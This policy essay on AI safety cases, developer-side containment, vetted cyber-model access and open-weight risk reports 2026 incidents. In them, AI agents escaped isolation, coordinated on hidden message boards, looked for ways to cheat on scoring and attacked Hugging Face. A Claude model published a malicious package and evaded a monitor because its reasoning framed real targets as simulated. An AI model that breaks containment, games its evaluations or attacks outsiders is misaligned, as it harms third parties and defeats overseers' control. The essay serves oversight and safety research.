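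Anthropic could test this by asking both versions the same questions on the same day. If the error rate were 33 per cent without the safeguards and 20 per cent with them, asking each version about 180 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The Oxford medical trial also needs qualifying, because its participants used a research platform connected to the models rather than the companies' own apps. The results therefore do not directly apply to ChatGPT as the public knew it in 2024. They apply more closely to a clinic that puts a plain chat window on its website and connects it to a general-purpose model. A developer claiming better results for its own app would have to run the trial on that app, and a clinic could use those results only if its chat window worked the same way.

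## AI laboratories as operators: the containment failures of 2026

Long before any customer uses a model, its developer trains it on the company's own computers, tests it and lets staff work with it. During this time, the developer is also the operator, its employees are the users and its internal software is the interface. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so safety depends more on how carefully the developer works. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during such tests.

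Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually place whatever the designer controls inside the system boundary, and that a boundary drawn too small leaves some risks out of the argument. A laboratory controls its own test environment and can inspect it, so by this rule its safety case should cover that environment, even if it leaves out the millions of customers the laboratory cannot inspect.

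### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym and intended them to work separately, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, and Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises.

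OpenAI wrongly assumed that its agents could not reach each other or the internet. ExploitGym's designers made a smaller mistake by including some exercises that had no solution. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these exercises.

Monitoring might have limited the damage, but OpenAI was not running it on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In practice, OpenAI relied on an inability argument, leaving out a safeguard because it thought the model too weak to need one.

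OpenAI's written rules also depended on the company's judgement of how capable a model was. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development once a model reached a "Critical" level of capability, so the company could fail to apply them to a model it underrated. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered models released to customers and only "in some cases" those used internally. The main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

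There had also been warnings. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that a model had gained administrator rights on an internal service on 26 June. According to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), staff began treating trouble with that service as a security incident on 5 July. The first of the test runs that led to the attack started two days later. OpenAI may not yet have understood what had happened, but a safety case that listed isolation as a claim would have required someone to ask on 5 July whether the claim was still true.

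Poor isolation does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joined it. The participants included more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. If the agents had declined, OpenAI would still have had a serious breach of its own rules, but Hugging Face would not have been attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not divide the fault more exactly, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour.

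### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. In all four, a Claude model was working on an exercise built by Irregular, an outside partner, and had to find a piece of data hidden in a practice system. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models entered the systems of real organizations. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

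Anthropic wrongly assumed that the partner's environment had no internet connection and wrote this into the instructions, but whether it was true depended on the partner's set-up. The technology news site TechSpot attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two. The error resembles a hospital's failure to check a manufacturer's condition of use, except that here the developer relied on someone else's work. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A simple way to support the claim that an environment is offline would be to have a program try to reach the internet before each exercise and block the exercise if it succeeds.

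Anthropic changed its mind about how much the models were at fault. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the targets as simulated. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identified two faults in the model, which it calls "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

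The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real. It may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the repeat runs.

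Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. The model and the operator were both necessary causes, so it makes little sense to give each a percentage of the blame. For a safety case, it is more useful to treat them as two factors:

*probability of an incident = probability that isolation fails × probability that the model then does harm*

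In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time. If isolation failed in one of every 100 such exercises, the expected number of incidents in 1,000 exercises would be eight for Mythos 5 and three for either newer model. Checking the connection more carefully, so that isolation failed only once in 1,000 exercises, would reduce the expected number to less than one for all three models. Anthropic warns that the rates may not carry over to real systems.

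The calculation treats the isolation as independent of the model. This assumption is reasonable for Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was open from the start. But OpenAI's agents worked to get around the barriers, so a more capable model could raise both factors at once. The fact that an environment contained a weaker model is then poor evidence that it will contain the next one.

In another case, AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so good isolation would not have helped. More of the fault therefore lay with the model, though AISI, as the operator, had chosen to connect a model without its usual cyber safeguards.

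### Risk reports and outside reviews

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described software that scans records of its models' work for sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour. After the incidents, Anthropic tested a main part of this software on the records of three of them. It would have flagged the Opus 4.7 incident. It would also have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm.

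The monitoring software would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the software flagged about 50 per cent. Without this test, readers of the August report would have had only a description of the safeguard and no reason to doubt it in such a case. Anthropic is changing the software because of the result.

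Anthropic ran that test itself. Outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI closely limited their work. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. The investigators could not run the main model, and they used AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 long records, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

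A reviewer who needs the company's invitation also has a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the four incidents is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, but Anthropic could have declined to sign it. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, and it has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder.

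### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs of dangerous cyber abilities in its next model, Astra, as reasons. Constantin reports that OpenAI began requiring new monitoring software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded feedback) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The software added about 20 per cent to the computing required, which gives a company a reason to exempt models it considers weak. The rule also required someone to judge how capable a model was.

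Isolation failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time, monitoring was running and detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes after that, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

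OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during the pause. Its guidelines would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

The technical part of OpenAI's training safety guidelines covers training, isolation and monitoring, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Developers should find and fix exercises that reward cheating, and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognizes a test. They should add several layers of isolation, repeatedly attack them to find weaknesses, and store records that nobody can alter. Monitors should catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause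 automatically.

The rest concerns the organization. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The Nimrod safety case lacked this kind of challenge. Senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A new discovery that undermines the safety case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

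Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish what they found. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading another model's work.

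These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong in July, but they depend on people who have reasons to let a run continue. The dissenter may have to criticize a project that colleagues have spent months on. The chief scientist, who holds one of the vetoes, explained that the company had underestimated the July model. Three vetoes offer little more protection than one if all the reviewers share such a mistake.

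Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more broadly that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, and companies could proceed dangerously with the reviewers' approval. Westover is criticizing a scheme in which outside auditors can halt development, but the worry applies at least as much to reviewers inside the company.

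The objection is strongest for claims about a model's intentions. The organizational claims are easier to test. OpenAI could send a false high-priority alert at three in the morning, leave it unanswered and see whether the training run pauses. It could also plant a serious flaw in a practice safety case and record whether the dissenter finds it.

### Reviews from research to release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the argument from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. Explicit rules therefore now cover a research model like the one in July, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

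According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors all of their research use. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's behaviour, filters and continued monitoring. Employees who use its coding agent normally have to switch on a tool that sends risky-looking actions back to them for a decision.

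The guidelines and the November account contain a mixture of evidence, promises and assumptions:

| Part of the argument | Treatment | Evidence so far, or evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects an escape | Supported claim, but weakly | It detected the September escape within 15 minutes; one success does not show how many it misses |
| A model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Supported claim, if drills confirm it | OpenAI gives the figure and a technical reason for the delay; repeated timings would strengthen it |
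| Isolation withstands the strongest models | Policy without evidence | OpenAI has its own models attack the barriers; a reviewer needs the number of attempts and successes |
| Unanswered alerts pause a run | Policy without evidence | Results of unannounced drills |
| A dissenter and senior reviewers can stop a run | Policy without evidence | Number of runs they changed or refused, with reasons |
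| Auditors can check the argument | Policy with first steps taken | Four outside groups are working at OpenAI; their findings would show whether the access was enough |
| Reviewers judge a model's abilities correctly | Assumption | The company's judgement was wrong in July |
| New misbehaviour resembles known kinds | Assumption | Tests with kinds that the monitor's designers have not seen |
| Employees reject dangerous actions by the coding agent | Assumption | An exercise with deliberately dangerous actions, as for the triage nurses |

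The 35-second figure is the most precise, but it measures only the time between an order and its effect. In September, most of the delay came before the work stopped, while people were checking what had happened. OpenAI has since arranged for work to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A drill should therefore measure the whole interval from first contact to last action.

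OpenAI has taken concrete steps toward outside access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The arrangements include a process for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. These matter because reviewers must be able to report the problems they find.

### What the guidelines leave out about customers and users

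The September guidelines are about training, so customers have almost no part in them. Outsiders appear mainly as people already affected by an incident. The November account covers the public release, but it treats users mainly as possible attackers. OpenAI looks across accounts for people who are using its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or trying to copy the models. It also looks for cases where a model itself has misbehaved.

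None of this would help the pharmacy's customer who does not mention her warfarin, or show whether a triage nurse corrects a wrong suggestion, because neither case involves an escape or an attack. The stage reviews also do not require operators to adopt OpenAI's internal protections as a condition of use. A company that connects a released agent to its own files does not get the isolated environment, and it may have nobody to answer an alert at night. Like Barrett's RobotCorp, it can acquire the AI but not the developer's oversight.

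Yet internal deployment could produce evidence that operators need. Thousands of ordinary work sessions would show how often the coding agent proposes a dangerous action, how often employees approve it, and what happens when the review tool is off. If OpenAI found that its staff approved one dangerous action in five, it could publish that figure and require operators to use a stronger check. Its employees know the technology unusually well, so an operator with less experienced staff would still have to repeat the measurements.

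## Vetted access and open weights: releases with and without control over users

A developer that cannot inspect millions of operators can instead supply its model to only a chosen few. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access in this way to models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At the opposite extreme, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who runs it. A safety case for a restricted release depends heavily on evidence about operators and users, which is almost unusable in a safety case for open weights.

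### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive work, such as searching code for flaws and simulating attacks on systems.

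In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to give them the model, but a company that runs important software can still be careless with passwords. Evidence that the partners are careful would have to come from the security requirements, which the announcement does not list.

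Anthropic also monitored how partners used the model. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on the model, describes software that looks for three kinds of request, from building computer worms to ordinary searches for flaws. The software did not block partners' requests. Blocking them would have stopped security teams from writing the working attacks they often need to test their own defences. But a request to attack a server can look the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed, so Anthropic would need the partner's records to check for that agreement.

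Anthropic kept the model restricted because it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so restricting access was a way to give defenders a head start.

### A leak on the first day

A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it reportedly still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected,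 according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. But the leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, which a safety case limited to the approved companies would not have covered.

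How long outsiders keep their access matters as well as how many obtain it. If ten outsiders a year each kept access for 14 days, they would have 140 days of use in total, compared with at most ten if the developer cut each one off within a day.

### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI chose to give more people access to its powerful cyber tools and to check who they were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In a plan published in April, OpenAI rejected limiting such capabilities to a few selected organizations.

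The two companies' models were similarly capable. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The companies therefore differed mainly in how much they were willing to rely on vetting users.

Individuals who apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme have to show government identification. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login tied to a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. Members without one return to standard access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. These checks make it harder to steal or invent an identity, but they reveal little about what a correctly identified person intends to do.

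Companies must describe their intended use and sign an additional contract. Under the terms OpenAI publishes with its application form, they may use the models only for authorized defensive work by their own staff. They may not share or sell access without written consent, and they must report suspected misuse immediately. If they break the terms, they must cover the cost of resulting claims against OpenAI. OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend a customer, but the contract does not mention audits.

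Most of the evidence that customers meet these conditions of use would come from the customers themselves. The duty to report misuse works only if the customer notices the misuse and is willing to admit it. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that its checks will not stop all misuse. It expects them, together with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk substantially, but does not estimate by how much.

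In June 2026, OpenAI also began letting approved security firms use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI has not checked those customers. Even an honest firm could sell a scan to someone who does not own the scanned system, so it would need to verify ownership every time. OpenAI's separate terms for government work prohibit resale and use in products for customers.

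### What a restricted release has to show

Neither company has published its reasoning as a safety case. The main claim of such a safety case might be that giving these organizations and people the model does not raise expected harm from cyberattacks above an acceptable level. That claim would need support from at least four smaller claims.

| Claim | What the developers have reported | Evidence still needed |
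|---|---|---|
| Approved people use the model only for defence | Anthropic selects organizations; OpenAI checks identities and intended uses | How many fake applications pass the checks; a sample of simulated attacks, each with the system owner's permission |
| Nobody else gains access through them | Security requirements, passkeys and a ban on sharing | The number of people with access; results of hired testers who try to get in through partners and contractors |
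| The developer notices misuse and stops it in time | Monitoring, and the right to suspend customers | The share of planted misuse that monitoring detects; the time until suspension |
| Defenders fix flaws before attackers find them | Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June | The share they have fixed, and how long each fix took |

The last claim is the weakest. Anthropic itself says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A long list of known but unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

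The evidence also has to keep up with the size of the programme. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In October, it opened three levels of access to security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Subscribers to any paid plan can now apply, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

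Suppose the checks wrongly approve one malicious applicant for every 1,000 members. A programme with 200 members would most likely contain none, since the expected number is 0.2, while one with 200,000 would contain about 200. The smaller programme could rely mostly on careful selection, but the larger one would have to assume that it had already admitted attackers and show that monitoring would catch them.

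### Ordinary accounts and cloud platforms

Most customers never go through such vetting. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for companies using its developer interface in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the checks verified organizations, not individual users. OpenAI would therefore still not know who the pharmacy chain's customers are.

Anthropic reduces its dependence on such checks by limiting the cyber capabilities available to unverified users. When filters on its public model, Fable 5, detect cyber work, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. In its report on the two models, Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That claim applies to almost all users, but it depends on the filters detecting cyber work.

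Filters can fail, so the developer also needs records of what customers do. Privacy protections limit these records, and some businesses have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. Anthropic required members of an earlier version of its cyber programme to give up such agreements, at least in a separate workspace. For Fable 5, it kept all customers' data for 30 days, which it said harmed its relations with them.

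A developer that keeps records for only thirty days may not recognize a slow attack. If someone spreads a project evenly over six months, the developer can see only about a sixth of it at once, unless it keeps records of suspicious use for longer. Keeping everything for six months would reveal more attacks, but a leak would then expose far more medical, legal and commercial secrets.

Cloud platforms add another organization between the developer and the user. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. OpenAI's trusted-access terms refer customers who use Amazon's platform to a different main contract. A safety case would need to state which company checks identities on each route, which one can read the traffic, and which one can end a customer's access. If the developer is responsible for detecting misuse but only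 the platform has the records, there may be no company monitoring for it.

New conditions on users can be hard to apply. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic does not explain why in the statement, but it presumably had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality at such short notice.

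The government was apparently worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the one method it had been shown was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such methods. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. The government lifted the remaining restrictions four days later.

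Whatever the merits of the order, Anthropic was able to take a model used by hundreds of millions of people out of service within about a day. Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

### How OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to consider that anyone can give an open model further training (fine-tuning), which can remove its refusals and improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI could therefore learn little about what users could do with the model by testing it only as released.

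In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could run code.

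The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The argument is a universal claim with three steps:

1. Nobody is likely to make gpt-oss much more dangerous than OpenAI's own specialists did.
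2. Even their version stayed below the danger threshold.
3. Therefore no user can get help above the threshold from gpt-oss, whoever they are.

The test directly supports the second step. The first step is a claim about every future user, and it gets weaker over time because people may discover better training methods. A developer that hosts its model can respond to such a discovery by changing the safeguards, as in the misuse case with its one-month deadline. After publishing the weights, it can only warn people. The safety case for an open release therefore needs a larger margin of safety than one for a model the developer can recall.

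It also covers only the harms the developer tested. A model too weak to help with a biological weapon may still be good enough to write millions of fraudulent emails.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo

An inability claim is much harder to make for the strongest open models of late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in October these models were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). That would put them roughly level with the best closed models of March or April, about when Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The estimate is an average over tests and does not prove that any open model equals Mythos Preview, but it fits Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

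Developers can fall back on a relative argument, that a new release adds little to what people can already download. Amazon could try this argument for Ergo, whose weights it released on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. Coding tests are only a rough guide to skill in cyberattacks, so Amazon would have to compare fine-tuned versions of both models on tasks like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

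Amazon has presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. That may be a good reason to publish the weights, but it does not change what an attacker could do with them.

The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot make the relative argument in this form, because its model is the best open model. It could only point to stronger closed models. Those have filters and account bans, so the fair comparison is with what an attacker can get from them despite these safeguards, not with what they can do when testers switch the safeguards off.

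Relative arguments can also allow large increases in harm to build up over several releases. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, the total increase would be 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), yet every developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. A safety case that uses a relative argument should therefore also compare the release with a fixed starting point.

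Large models are expensive to run, but this only weakly supports a claim about who can misuse them, and the support will weaken further as computing gets cheaper. Mistral Large 4, released in October, has a trillion weights. Storing each in one byte takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An amateur attacker with a $1,000 budget could not buy a machine with that much memory, but could rent one for a few hours or pay a company that hosts the model.

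### OpenAI's proposal for shared duties

Governments can, however, regulate companies that host open models. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for cyber defence that includes these companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, "inference providers" (services that host and run models), operators and users.

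The EU's AI Act also divides duties between companies, but OpenAI's list names the host separately. Naming the host separately matters for a model like Mistral Large 4 because the company hosting it may be the only one that can see how customers use it. A government could require hosts to check large customers' identities, investigate signs of cyberattacks and stop serving customers who carry them out.

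These duties would not stop a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines, because the group is host, operator and user at once and will not report itself. The proposal would be more useful against amateurs who rent access and against careless companies. A duty to "secure" a system also needs a test, such as requiring hosts to show how much planted misuse they detect. Without a test, hosts could meet the duty by writing another description of their policies.

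OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. It also recently failed to secure its own systems, and the blueprint cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards.

### Claims about society's defences

If a developer can neither limit who uses an open model nor show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, it can only argue that society can withstand what attackers do with the model. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument in their misuse case but leave it out of scope. A safety case based on it would have to include claims about banks, hospitals and software companies that may never use the model.

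In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) makes the argument for cybersecurity. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. He adds that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years, but these tools have not transformed their operations.

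These are reasons for optimism, but they do not show that a particular release is safe. More defenders help only if they act, and a small hospital with one IT technician does not benefit from a large bank's computing power. Saxe wrote in July 2026, and days later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the past behaviour of human attackers may also be a poor guide to what agents will do.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory* makes a similar claim for companies that use agents to continuously find and repair flaws. It argues that defenders can stay ahead of attackers who use open models because defenders can give agents direct access to their own code and use stronger, closed models. OpenAI recently put more than 250 people to work on its own flaws. But *Defense Factory* notes that a repair recorded as complete has not necessarily been independently verified, and that its chart of defenders keeping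 pace shows neither measurements nor forecasts.

A developer could gather better evidence before publishing weights by giving a sample of hospitals and water companies several months with the model, then hiring testers to attack those organizations with a fine-tuned version. If the testers broke into 30 of 100 organizations with the new model and 29 with older tools, the claim that society was ready would have some support. If they broke into 60 with the new model, the developer would have learned that society was not ready.

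An organization that runs an open-weight model can still write a safety case for ordinary harms. A hospital that runs one in its triage product, for example, can test its nurses with it and record the results. The hospital also has an advantage over customers of closed models because no developer can withdraw the version it tested. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) warns that many organizations adopting open models for lower costs and greater control are not addressing the accompanying risks. The hospital gains control over updates but takes on security and monitoring that a developer might otherwise provide.

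### Whether evidence about users favours closed models

A safety case that counts controls over users seems to reward companies for keeping their models closed. Those companies then decide who may use the best tools to defend themselves. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Governments can interfere with access too. The US order in June also shut out defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

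Supporters of open models also make a political argument. In the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open models are essential to activists who oppose authoritarian governments, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop a revolution that would empower the public. An activist in such a country would be taking a risk if she sent identification to a foreign company and let it store her conversations. Saxe worries that if American developers stop releasing open models, companies in democracies will come to depend on Chinese models to run commands on their servers.

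Developers should get credit for evidence, not for keeping a model closed. A company that restricts its model but cannot say how many people have access, or how quickly it would notice a leak, has little evidence that its restrictions work. Its one clear advantage over a developer that releases open weights is that it can change or withdraw the model, and a fair method should take that into account.

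But the objection is right that a misuse case leaves out the damage a model helps prevent. If the case includes only attacks carried out with the model, restricting access can never look harmful. Suppose an open release would let attackers cause an extra $30 million of damage a year, but would also help organizations without privileged access prevent $50 million. The misuse case would include only the $30 million and so weigh against release, although release would reduce total damage by $20 million. If the figures were reversed, comparing total damage would favour restriction.

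Developers should therefore estimate both amounts, including the losses of defenders whom they turn away. Those losses are hard to estimate because they depend on how many of these defenders would use the model and how quickly they would repair the flaws it found. Anthropic and OpenAI could provide a first indication by publishing separate repair times for the small and large organizations in their programmes.
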